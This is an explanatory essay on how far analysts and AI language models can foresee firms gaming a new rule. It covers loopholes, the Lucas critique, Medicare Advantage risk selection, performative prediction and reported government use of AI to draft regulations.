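# How far AI can foresee the gaming of rules it helps write

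## What it means to foresee a response to a rule

Governments have long tried to predict what a new law or regulation will do before it takes effect. This is difficult largely because people and firms adapt to the rule. A company that faces a new tax or safety standard will look for the cheapest way to comply, which may follow the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. Economists and tax officials built tools to forecast such behaviour well before modern AI. Officials now draft rules with large language models (text-producing AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude), and researchers use the same models to simulate how people will react to a rule or to search a draft for weak points. How much a forecaster can foresee with any of these tools depends on what they are trying to predict.

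Take an invented city ordinance. Any data centre that draws more than 20 megawatts of power must keep its noise down at night and pay the city $1 million a year towards the water system. A company has plans for a 54-megawatt site. It has at least five ways to meet the ordinance:

- It complies, which means buying quieter cooling equipment and paying the charge.
- It shrinks the project to 19 megawatts.
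- It relabels the project. Three subsidiaries each own an 18-megawatt building on the same plot, and on paper no data centre there crosses the threshold.
- It moves the project over the county line.
- It builds all 54 megawatts, reports 19, and hopes that nobody checks.

A regulated party is a person or organisation, such as a company, that a rule binds. A strategic response is a change the party makes in its behaviour to reduce the rule's burden or gain more from the rule. Shrinking, relabelling, moving and lying are all examples.

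A loophole is a narrower category, a course of action that satisfies a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. The three subsidiaries are a clear case, since the same machines make the same noise and use the same water. Shrinking the site to 19 megawatts is harder to classify. It partly serves the rule's purpose if the council wanted quiet nights, but it is a loophole if the council wanted money for its pipes, because the smaller site pays nothing. Identifying a loophole therefore requires knowing the rule's purpose as well as its wording, and councils often pass a rule for several reasons at once.

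Regulatory arbitrage means restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies, while the activity's economic substance stays much the same. The subsidiaries fit this definition too, and so does the move if the new site serves the same customers and pumps from the same river. The two terms overlap but are not identical, because a firm can profit from a misprint in a statute without restructuring anything.

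Lawyers also separate avoidance, which stays within the law, from evasion, which breaks it. Reporting 19 megawatts from a 54-megawatt site is evasion. The subsidiaries are avoidance, at least until a court decides otherwise. Some legislatures have made the line between the two depend on judgement. FM magazine's *UK introduces anti-abuse rule to prevent abusive tax arrangements* (2013) describes the UK's general anti-abuse rule as covering tax schemes that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A scheme can therefore satisfy each specific provision and still be caught by the general rule. The distinction matters to a forecaster mostly because it affects what evidence is available. Avoiders tend to leave paperwork, while evaders hide what they do, and how many people evade depends heavily on their odds of getting caught.

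### Discovery and sizing

Foresight about all this involves two jobs. Discovery means identifying a strategy that a rule makes possible. Sizing means estimating how many parties will use the strategy, how soon, and at what cost to the rule's aim. A little notation makes the relation between them plain. Write the loss to the rule's aim in year $t$ as

$$L(t) = \sum_{s} n_s(t)\, c_s$$

where $n_s(t)$ is the number of parties using strategy $s$ in that year and $c_s$ is what each of them costs the rule's aim. Discovery settles which strategies appear in the sum. Sizing supplies the numbers. A strategy that nobody thought of goes in at zero.

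Suppose ten companies each plan one site above the 20-megawatt threshold, so the city expects to collect $10 million a year. But seven of them split their sites among subsidiaries and only three pay, so the city collects $3 million.

Two analysts had advised the council. Ana spotted the subsidiary trick when she read the draft, but she judged that legal fees and nervous lenders would deter most companies. She guessed that one in ten would try it, so she forecast $9 million. Ben never thought of subsidiaries. He looked up similar charges in neighbouring counties, found that they had raised about 30 cents for every dollar expected, and forecast $3 million.

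Ben got the number right for the wrong reason. He assumed that the missing companies would move away, and he advised the council to agree on a common charge with its neighbours, which would do nothing about the subsidiaries. Ana's forecast was three times too high, but hers was the warning the council could act on. One added sentence, treating all buildings on a plot under common ownership as a single data centre, would have closed the loophole. An amendment like this, which closes a known loophole, is called a patch. Ben also relied on old charges to predict the response to a new one, a habit that economists distrust because of the Lucas critique.

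Neither job substitutes for the other. A drafter who has a list of forty possible loopholes with no numbers attached can't tell which to close first, and each patch makes the rule longer and more burdensome for parties who never meant to game it. Timing also matters. If the seven companies need three years to reorganise, the city collects its full $10 million a year until then, and a council might reasonably accept the revenue for now and close the loophole later.

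### The forecasting tools

The simplest tool is the static estimate, which assumes that nobody changes behaviour. For the ordinance, it is ten sites times $1 million. Hardly anyone believes the assumption, but the figure is easy to calculate and check, and useful as a baseline. A costing, an official estimate of what a measure will raise or cost, often starts with a static figure and then reduces it to allow for expected changes in behaviour.

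Microsimulation applies a rule's formulas to records of many people or firms and adds up the results. The city would enter each site's planned power draw, and a program would calculate each owner's charge. This shows details that an average would obscure, such as several sites just above the threshold that could get under it by shrinking slightly. Behaviour stays fixed unless an analyst adds an assumption about how it would change, so the method helps mainly with sizing.

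In an agent-based model, many simulated agents act and react according to programmed or learned rules. One simulated company might split its site, and others might copy it once they see that it saved money. A modeller can use this to study how quickly a strategy spreads, which a single calculation over fixed records leaves out. The agents still choose from an action set, the list of actions the model allows, so no agent will form a subsidiary if the modeller left that option off the list.

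A language-model agent is a simulated person or firm whose choices come from a large language model. The modeller describes the company and the ordinance in ordinary language, asks what the company does next, and gets an answer in ordinary language. The answer can include the subsidiary trick even if nobody listed it beforehand. It is much harder to check whether the share of simulated companies that choose the trick resembles the share of real ones that do.

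In an AI loophole search, someone gives a model the draft rule and asks for ways to satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. The model returns a list of candidate strategies with little or no estimate of their scale. The search does not include a simulated population.

### What governments do with AI in late 2026

Most known government uses of AI in rule-making are for writing and sorting text. The most ambitious federal plan in the United States is the Department of Transportation's. In early 2026 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported from department records and interviews with six staff members that the agency meant to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told colleagues "we want good enough". At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter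 put Gemini's share of the writing at 80% to 90%. One attendee recalled that the sample notice seemed to lack the actual regulatory text. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, according to a staff member briefed on it.

Other public bodies also use AI to draft or revise rules, or plan to. The Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations for repeal and drafts regulatory documents (Ascher, 2026, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*). In 2025, Virginia's governor ordered every state agency to use software from the start-up Vulcan Technologies in a drive to cut regulation by a third, according to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* Congressional staff and outside groups draft bills with chatbots, and the House's drafting lawyers now spend longer repairing those bills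 than they would writing them from scratch, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. The United Arab Emirates has announced that AI will help write and update its laws (Schneier on Security, *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*).

The fullest record of an official doing this comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of some 20,000 people. It had no building standards for data centres when its manager, Lee Spell, heard talk of one coming. The reporter Steven Hsieh obtained Spell's ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions and described it in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). In December 2025 Spell found regulations proposed in another Georgia county and told ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland, which it did in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote most of the final ordinance, including the standards for water and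 noise, and the council passed it 3–0 less than three months later.

The council later rescinded the ordinance. The text cited a zoning district that the city reportedly doesn't have, and the water superintendent did not recognise one of its fees and called another a mistake, according to Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. Wilkins reports in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (2026) that Spell had also skipped a public hearing that state law requires. After the ordinance passed, a landowner applied to rezone about 700 acres of forest for a technology park with room for data centres. The ordinance may not have prompted the application, but a council would want warning of a response on that scale before it votes.

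Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review. *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (AI Governance Institute, 2026) reports that some drafting sessions lasted as little as three minutes, and that nobody told the council before its votes that ChatGPT had written the text. The errors found in the data-centre ordinance were factual errors about Kingsland. A careful reader with local knowledge could have corrected all of them and still left a rule that developers could game.

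The Kingsland case is known only because Spell handed over his files. Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments, and a handful sent back screenshots of a few chats. AI's role in federal rules is no easier to trace. Bridget Dooling, a scholar of administrative law at Ohio State University, argues in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that agencies use AI to write regulations but do not say which ones. Anyone who wants to challenge a rule because AI helped write it must first find out that it did. Guidance from the National Archives may make this harder, because AI use for "personal convenience" falls outside the record-keeping rules, as Will reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (2026).

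Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written public comments, considers them, and explains the final version. If the agency ignores a significant comment, a court may strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious" (Broughel, *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, 2026). In a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI. The Act requires reasoned decision-making, and nobody can generally trace how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, adds that a model may misstate or disregard evidence in the record, and that an agency relying on AI must justify that choice of method. An agency that relied on an AI forecast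 of how firms will respond to a rule would presumably have to justify that choice too.

Public comments are one of the oldest ways of learning how firms will respond to a rule, since regulated firms use them to tell the agency how it would work out, though they may not be candid. Here too the known use of AI is mostly clerical. According to SEJ, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that labels each comment as supporting, opposing or neutral. These labels show commenters' attitudes but not what they would do once the rule applied.

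### Drafting a rule and forecasting its effects

The fluency of a draft rule is not evidence of its consequences. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told McQue that language models cannot supply the policy judgement that effective legislation needs, because all they do is predict the next word. That reason seems inadequate, since a system trained to predict words can still write out a workable tax dodge. But his conclusion about drafting holds without it. Asking for an ordinance is different from asking what developers will do about it, and Spell's prompt, "rewrite this as a new ordinance", was a request for a draft.

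The OECD's *AI in Government* describes a British tool called Parlex that predicts how parliament will react to a policy, and a separate tool, Lex, for drafting. Germany's statistical office is developing systems to estimate the cost of complying with draft laws. Neither Parlex nor the German systems predict how firms might try to get around a rule. Ascher suggests that agencies could have models "red-team" a proposal, meaning attack it as an opponent would, but cites no agency that does this.

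Documented cases of a government using AI to test a draft for gaming are hard to find, but so little is disclosed that this is weak evidence that none exist. The closest case is from Estonia, where an amendment meant to raise the tax on all remote gambling named games of skill but left out games of chance. As a result, online casinos would owe nothing for 2026, costing the state about €2 million a month. Ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff and the president's office had all missed the omission. *From Slip-Up to Solution* describes how Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gave the law and the amendment to Claude and Gemini and asked for inconsistencies. Both found the omission immediately. Ilves already knew from the news that there was a mistake, so his test was easier than the one a drafter faces.

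Ilves then built a tool that runs every draft bill in parliament through an AI model, and officials told him that they had used it to find and correct slips in bills they were working on. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, thinks AI can help to spot and close exploitable loopholes, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* But the officials described using a private citizen's tool informally, to fix drafting slips. A casino that pays no tax because the law is missing a word hasn't had to game the law. Testing for gaming would mean restoring the word and asking what the casino would do next. The tool also offers little help in judging how serious a problem is, because its severity ratings come from a very simple prompt, and Ilves admits that some of the problems it marks as high risk are "very pedantic".

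## Why past behaviour misleads when the rule changes

Ben, the analyst, got the invented city's revenue right by looking up what similar charges had raised elsewhere. Most forecasts of behaviour are made the same way, by finding out how people responded last time and assuming that they will do it again. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that this method fails when the policy itself changes, which is the case a policymaker cares about most. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, was about the large economic models of his day, but it applies to any rule that people can respond to.

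### The argument, premise by premise

Economists in the 1970s described an economy with equations of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$ (output, prices, employment), $x_t$ contains outside influences, including whatever the government sets, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random shocks. The numbers in $\theta$ describe how people respond, for example how much of an extra dollar they spend. An economist would choose the form of $F$, estimate $\theta$ from past data, and try out policies by changing $x$ while keeping $\theta$ fixed.

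Lucas's objection runs as follows:

1. The equations in $F$ stand for decisions that people and firms make about spending, investing and setting prices.
2. People make those decisions by working out what is best for them, given what they expect to happen.
3. What they expect, and therefore what is best for them, depends on the policy rule in force.
4. So a new rule changes the decisions, and $\theta$ changes with them.

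Lucas wrote the parameters that describe people's behaviour as $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the policy rule. A forecaster needs $\theta(\lambda_{\text{new}})$ but can estimate only $\theta(\lambda_{\text{old}})$ from data collected under the old rule. Collecting more of that data only makes the estimate of $\theta(\lambda_{\text{old}})$ more precise.

The argument only needs people to respond to the rule in some systematic way, so it still works if premise 2 is too strong, as it looks to be, since people are not perfect calculators. A bigger gap is that the argument doesn't establish how much $\theta$ will change or how quickly. The change might be only 1%, or take ten years, and Lucas himself expected most adaptation to be slow.

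Lucas also granted that the models of his day forecast the next few quarters well. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to fit the latest errors, so the models tracked changes in $\theta$ without explaining them. He concluded that a good short-term record was no evidence of how well a model would forecast under a new policy.

### The Phillips curve and a tax credit

Lucas's best-known case is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when prices are rising fast. In the big models, a government could get permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

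Lucas showed how the same pattern could turn up in the data with no such offer behind it. Imagine sellers in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises more than it expected, it can't tell whether customers want more of the product, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are going up, which isn't. So it assumes a bit of both and produces somewhat more. Across all the markets, output relative to its normal level $y^*_t$ comes to

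$$y_t - y^*_t = w\beta\,(\Delta p_t - \pi)$$

where $\Delta p_t$ is actual inflation and $\pi$ is the average inflation that sellers have come to expect. $\beta$ measures how strongly sellers raise output when they think their own price has gone up relative to others, and $w$ is the share of any surprise that they put down to their own market.

Suppose $w\beta$ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years. An economist who plots the data will find that output, as a percentage above normal, equals half the inflation rate, minus 1. This line may fit the data very well. If the government then aims for 6% inflation, the line predicts output 2% above normal. But once sellers expect 6%, the bracket averages zero and output returns to normal. The "minus 1" reflected the old inflation rate, so it changed with the policy. The slope can change too. If policy makes inflation more erratic, sellers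 learn to attribute most price rises to general inflation, and $w$ falls. Only $\beta$ can plausibly be called a structural parameter, a quantity meant to stay the same when the rule changes.

A relationship estimated from past behaviour can keep working for a while after the rule changes, until people realise what has changed. Lucas noted that estimated Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of his time, but then missed the shift in the curve that the inflation caused.

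Another of Lucas's examples, a tax credit for firms that buy equipment, is closer to the gaming of rules. Economists estimate the credit's effect by assuming that firms believe it is permanent. If firms know that it comes and goes, they will shift projects into the years when it is available. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated that switching it on would have about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method gave. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower that figure somewhat. The standard forecast is still several times too low, even though the firms do nothing devious and only change when they invest.

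### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People often confuse the Lucas critique with two other warnings from the 1970s. Goodhart's law is the British economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Campbell's law is the American psychologist Donald Campbell's claim that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and distort the activity it is meant to measure.

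The data-centre ordinance can illustrate all three. Suppose the city wants to protect its water and bases its charge on power use, because sites that draw more power also use more water. Companies then install cooling that saves electricity but uses more water, and the link between the two weakens. This is Goodhart's law. Or suppose the city judges its inspectors by the number of noise complaints, and the inspectors start talking residents out of complaining. This is Campbell's law. The Lucas critique applies if the city doubles its charge from $1 million to $2 million and assumes that the same share of companies will stay and pay. That assumption can be wrong even if nobody games a proxy or manipulates a statistic, because people choose again when the terms change. The critique is therefore broader than the two laws, and it suggests modelling that choice as a remedy.

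### A levy and a change of wording

A small example shows how far the remedy goes. A government charges each of 100 firms $100 a year for being above a size threshold. A firm can avoid the levy by shrinking, which would cost it between $0 and $1,000 a year in lost business, with these costs spread evenly across the firms. The ten firms that would lose less than $100 shrink, and the other 90 pay a total of $9,000 a year.

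One forecaster concludes from this that one firm in ten escapes. If the levy rises to $110, she forecasts revenue of $9,900, but 11 firms escape and the government collects $9,790, so she is off by about 1%. If the levy rises to $500, she forecasts $45,000, but half the firms escape and the government collects $25,000. Past behaviour predicts revenue well after the small increase but very badly after the large one.

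A second forecaster does what Lucas would advise and models the firm's choice. His structural parameter is the cost of shrinking, which doesn't depend on the levy, and he gets both numbers right. But from data at a levy of $100, he can learn only that a tenth of firms can shrink for less than $100. To estimate the other firms' costs, he must either assume that costs are evenly spread and happen to be right, or find years when the levy was different.

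Now the government keeps the levy at $100 but applies the threshold to each site instead of each firm. Every firm has one large site. Splitting it into two smaller ones costs between $0 and $200, again evenly spread, and this cost is unrelated to the firm's cost of shrinking. Half of the firms can split for less than $100. A firm pays the levy only if shrinking and splitting would each cost more than $100, which has a 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, chance. So 55 firms avoid the levy and revenue is $4,500.

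Under the old wording splitting was pointless, because the firm's total size counted, so nobody did it and the records contain no trace of it. If the second forecaster's model has only "pay" and "shrink" in its action set, it gives $9,000, the same as the crude method. Better estimates of the cost of shrinking won't help him at all. Suppose he does think of splitting, but guesses that it costs as much as shrinking. He then expects 81 firms to pay and forecasts $8,100. He has made the discovery and is still out by 80%, because the old data can't supply the cost of something that no firm had a reason to do. (Why models leave out strategies like this is a large subject in its own right.)

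### Medicare Advantage

A real rule change in American health insurance followed much the same pattern. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays private insurers a fixed sum for each person who joins their Medicare Advantage plans. Before 2004 the sum depended mostly on the person's age, sex and county. Insurers had to accept anyone who applied, yet the people who joined cost much less to treat than the payment was meant to cover. So in 2004 Medicare began to phase in a formula that paid more for people with any of about 70 groups of diseases. Officials fitted it to the bills of patients in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service. The new formula explained 11% of the variation in those patients' costs, up from 1% under the old one.

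In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014) explain why this could backfire even though it was a clear improvement in theory. Their simplest model has equal numbers of three kinds of patient, and insurers that can spend money to attract the kind they want, for example through targeted advertising.

| Patient | Cost of care | Old payment | Profit under old payment | New payment | Profit under new payment |
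|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 8 | 0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Cancer, in chemotherapy | 13 | 8 | −7 | 9.5 | −5.5 |

The profits are net of the cost of attracting each patient, which is 1 for healthy people and 2 for the others. Under the old payment, insurers try to attract healthy people, and the government overpays by 3 for each. If the same people joined at the new payment of 5, as a static estimate assumes, the overpayment would fall to zero. But under the reform insurers try to attract cancer patients in remission, and the overpayment rises to 3.5.

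To test whether this happened, Brown and colleagues used a survey of roughly 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006. They compared people who left traditional Medicare for a private plan with people who stayed, before and after the reform. Both groups had been in traditional Medicare the year before, so the researchers could use their bills to work out what the new formula would have predicted for each person, even in years before it existed.

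Before 2004, people who switched had cost $2,847 a year less than those who stayed, and the reform did not detectably change that gap. The switchers did look sicker on paper after the reform, as their average risk score, which the formula turns into a payment, had been 0.305 below the stayers' and rose by 0.106. But for a given score, their costs fell by more than $1,200 relative to the stayers'. Insurers were enrolling people who had more diagnoses but were about as cheap as those they had enrolled before.

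The new formula predicted costs well for people who had switched before 2004, so anyone who tested it on them would have approved it. The reform would have worked if the same sort of people had kept joining, but the formula failed to predict costs for the people who joined because of it.

The size of the damage is less certain. Brown and colleagues found no evidence that overpayments fell on net. Using death rates as a stand-in for costs, they put the increase from selection at $317 per person a year. Their larger figure, about 9% of average spending, also includes a general rise in payments that Medicare gave insurers over the same period, so the smaller number is the better measure of the strategic response. They could not establish how insurers selected enrollees, though there are hints. One disease group combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, and breast cancer costs about $1,900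 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After the reform, women in that group became more likely to join a private plan, but men did not. Evidence from 2007 and 2008 is mixed, with one study finding as much selection as before and another finding less. By then base payments were so generous that insurers could do well without being selective.

An analyst in 2003 could have foreseen a good part of this. Medicare's own records showed the key fact, that costs vary much more among sick people than among healthy ones. The analyst also needed the idea that insurers might look for cheap patients within a diagnosis. Even then, the net effect would have been hard to predict. If the two cancer patients in the table cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, insurers make the same switch, but the overpayment falls from 3 to 2.5 and the reform counts as a modest success.

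### Does the critique matter in practice?

Lucas thought forecasting was still possible. If a government announces a rule and people understand it, an economist can try to estimate how behaviour varies with the rule, which is why he wrote that policymakers must take citizens "into their confidence". In structural estimation, the programme that followed, economists estimate the preferences, costs and technology behind people's choices, then use them to work out what people would choose under a new rule. This is a lot of work, and it makes sense only if the simpler method fails badly enough.

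Keynesians in the 1970s and 1980s dismissed the Lucas critique as a general principle with no relevance to practical modelling, according to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) reviewed every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper, and found virtually no evidence for the critique. The usual test is whether an estimated equation for behaviour, such as the public's demand for money, stays stable across a known change in policy. It often does. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), which pooled the published results, reports that support for the critique disappears once models of questionable design are excluded.

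The problem may be the test. In *Essays on the Effects of Fiscal and Monetary Policy*, Lindé (1999) built an artificial economy in which the critique was true. He changed its monetary policy to match estimates for three chairmen of the US Federal Reserve (Arthur Burns, Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan), then ran the standard test on the resulting data. The test failed to detect any change far too often. The published version, *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001), concludes that the test can't detect the critique in samples as small as those economists have.

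Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found one reason why standard tests can miss the breaks that a policy change causes in economic equations. The tests assume that the random errors in an equation are equally large before and after the change, but a new policy can alter their size too. In their simulations, the standard test caught the break in the output and inflation equations no more than 10% of the time, and a version that allowed for unequal errors caught it about five times as often. On US data from 1960 to 2005, the corrected test found breaks in the equations for output, inflation and interest rates, all in the early 1980s, shortly after the Federal Reserve began fighting inflation much more aggressively. The uncorrected test missed the breaks in output and inflation.

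So the old finding of "virtually no evidence" is weak evidence of stability. It also concerns monetary policy, where no single firm stands to gain much by reorganising itself around the central bank's habits. A size threshold or a payment formula is different, because it offers a particular sum to anyone who can meet its terms. I expect the critique to apply more strongly there, and the Medicare case fits that, though one case isn't enough to settle it. The sceptics have a point about small changes, since raising the levy from $100 to $110 barely reduced the crude forecaster's accuracy.

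### Structural parameters that move

Even the quantities that economists call structural may shift with policy. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, tested this by simulating an economy in which households differ in wealth and earning power and each decides whether to work. They then fitted a model with a single "representative" household to the economy's totals, a common approach in modern macroeconomics. By the usual standards the model fitted very well, far better than a flexible statistical model.

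When taxes and transfers changed, every household's preferences stayed the same, but the preferences estimated for the representative household moved. The estimated response of work to wages depends on how many households are nearly indifferent between working and not working, and fiscal policy changes that number. Raising transfers from 36% to 50% of tax revenue reduced hours worked by 5.25%. The fitted model had predicted, with 90% confidence, a fall of between 3.04% and 3.22%. It also ranked a labour tax cut as the best of five policies, when the larger transfers did more for welfare.

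Some forecasts held up. A rise in the tax on capital left the estimated parameters almost unchanged, because the simple model already included the main way that tax works. Calling a quantity "structural" is therefore a claim about that quantity under a particular change of rule. In the levy example, the cost of splitting a site might well stay the same when the rate changes, then fall sharply when law firms start selling a standard package for it.

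### What a model trained on human behaviour has learned

A large language model has learned far more about human behaviour than any economist's data set contains. When it predicts how firms will respond to a new rule, it may be using some understanding of why firms act as they do, or repeating what they did under old rules. "LLM Economist", which simulates a tax economy with language-model agents, claims that this approach mitigates the Lucas critique.

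There is a reasonable case that a language model can predict how people will respond to a new rule. Lucas's solution was to learn how behaviour varies with the rule, which requires seeing many rules. An economist studying one country's tax may have two or three regimes to compare. The model's training text covers thousands of taxes, subsidies and licensing schemes from many countries and centuries, along with accounts of how people responded. It also includes court judgments, accountants' guides and planning memos that explain why a company split itself in two and what it hoped to save. When the model first encounters a per-site threshold, it should be able to work out that splitting sites now pays, even with no record of anyone doing so under that rule.

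However, text about behaviour over-represents schemes that ended up in court or that somebody advertised, and schemes that worked quietly left fewer records. It is also much easier to learn from text that a trick exists than what it costs. In the levy example, the difference between $8,100 and $4,500 is due entirely to the cost of splitting, and a model trained on everything ever written about corporate structure could still lack that figure.

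Much of this text also dates from a time when legal and tax advice was expensive. Lucas acknowledged in a footnote that technology can shift parameters as well as policy can, and AI is lowering the price of advice. If cheap AI advice cut the range of splitting costs from $0–$200 to $0–$100, every firm in the example would escape the levy and it would raise nothing. A model that had learned perfectly how firms behaved in 2015 would not predict this.

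Impressive answers about familiar rules don't show that a model can predict responses to new ones, for the same reason that short-term accuracy didn't in 1976. A model that correctly predicts the response to a well-known tax may be repeating accounts from its training data. A better test is to change a single phrase in an invented rule, such as "per firm" to "per site", and check whether the predicted response changes as it should. The tester can also change the stated cost of splitting and check whether the predicted number of escapes changes accordingly. A model that passes has at least some structure, meaning that it can work out a choice from the terms it is given. Testing whether it can supply realistic terms itself requires real rules that took effect after its training ended.

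I suspect these models have learned enough structure to help find new ways of gaming a rule, but still rely on past patterns to estimate how many firms will use them. Models can learn from the written record how incentives work, and so recognise when a new wording makes splitting worthwhile, but predicting how many firms will split requires current costs, which are often in private quotes or known only to tax advisers.

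## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose the city announces a forecast that most data-centre companies will split their sites among subsidiaries. Lenders may conclude that splitting is normal, and more companies will do it. Or the city may hire more inspectors because of its forecast, and fewer companies will do it. Social scientists call this reflexivity, a loop in which people's beliefs about a situation change the situation. It differs from the Lucas critique, in which a new rule changes behaviour whether or not anybody makes a forecast, because here the forecast can change behaviour even if the rule stays the same.

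In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would cause activity that altered the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a rumour that a sound bank is failing, which makes depositors withdraw their money until it does fail. His definition requires the belief to be false at the start (quoted in Biggs, 2011, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*). The philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" is broader and includes predictions that prevent what they predict. If traders hear that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, they will sell on the third day and the fall will come early. The investor George Soros later explained financial booms by a continuing loop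 in which banks lend against land, the lending pushes up land prices, and the higher prices make the loans look safe.

### When a published forecast can still come true

Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, proved that a forecast can change behaviour and still be correct. Let $f$ be the published forecast and $R(f)$ the outcome once people have reacted to it. A correct forecast is a fixed point of $R$, a number $f^*$ with $R(f^*) = f^*$. At least one exists if the outcome is bounded and $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

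The proof is short for a share between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0 is either right or too low, because the outcome can't be negative, and a forecast of 1 is either right or too high, because the outcome can't exceed 1. If neither is right, the gap between outcome and forecast goes from positive to negative without jumping as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, so the gap must be zero at some forecast in between, and that forecast is right. For several linked forecasts, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

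Take a regulator who has to forecast the share $f$ of firms that will use an exemption. The regulator sets enforcement to match, so a higher forecast means more auditors, and auditors put firms off. The true share is

$$R(f) = 0.6 - b f$$

or zero if the formula goes negative. With a forecast of zero and no auditors, 60% of firms would use the exemption. The number $b$ measures how strongly the forecast, and the enforcement that comes with it, deters them. Setting $R(f) = f$ gives a correct forecast of $f^* = 0.6/(1+b)$. If $b$ is 0.5, that is 40%, since enforcement for 40% lowers use by 20 points. If $b$ is 1.5, it is 24%.

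A regulator who doesn't know $b$ might publish a forecast, observe the true share, publish that share as the next forecast, and carry on. These are the forecasts that result, in per cent:

| Forecast | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th | 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0.5$ | 60 | 30 | 45 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
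| $b = 1.5$ | 25 | 22.5 | 26.3 | 20.6 | 29.1 | 16.4 | 35.4 | 6.9 | 49.6 | 0 | 60 |

Each round multiplies the error by $-b$. When $b$ is 0.5, a regulator who starts 20 points out soon reaches the correct forecast, but when $b$ is 1.5, one who starts a single point out ends up alternating between 0 and 60% forever. A correct forecast exists in the second case too, but this procedure moves away from it. A more cautious regulator, who moved only halfway towards each observed share, would approach it, going from 25% to 23.8% and then 24.1%.

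Now suppose the auditors come only if the forecast reaches 50%. Every firm uses the exemption unless the auditors come, in which case none does. A forecast of 49% leads to 100% use, and a forecast of 50% leads to none. Every possible forecast misses by at least 50 points.

Firms rarely cause a jump like this. Each firm makes an all-or-nothing choice, but firms differ in size, willingness to take risks and legal advice, so their combined response is fairly smooth. (With only ten firms, the share moves in steps of ten percentage points, so a forecast of 24% can't come exactly true, but it can come close.) Officials are more likely to cause a jump, because they often act on cut-offs. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set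 level. They cite evidence from Wisconsin's public schools that the actual chance of graduating jumps at that level.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem because people react to their models' predictions too. A navigation app that recommends the fastest road can send enough drivers down it to cause a jam, to take an example from the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the subject its mathematical framework. Their "distribution map" $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ plays the part of $R$. For a model with parameters $\theta$, it gives the whole distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. In lending, for example, it would cover who applies, what their finances look like and who defaults. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss, or error, on a data point $Z$,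 its performative risk is

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

The parameters appear twice in the performative risk, because changing the model changes both its predictions and the data it has to predict. A model is performatively stable if, on the data it brings about, no other model does better, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data it would itself bring about.

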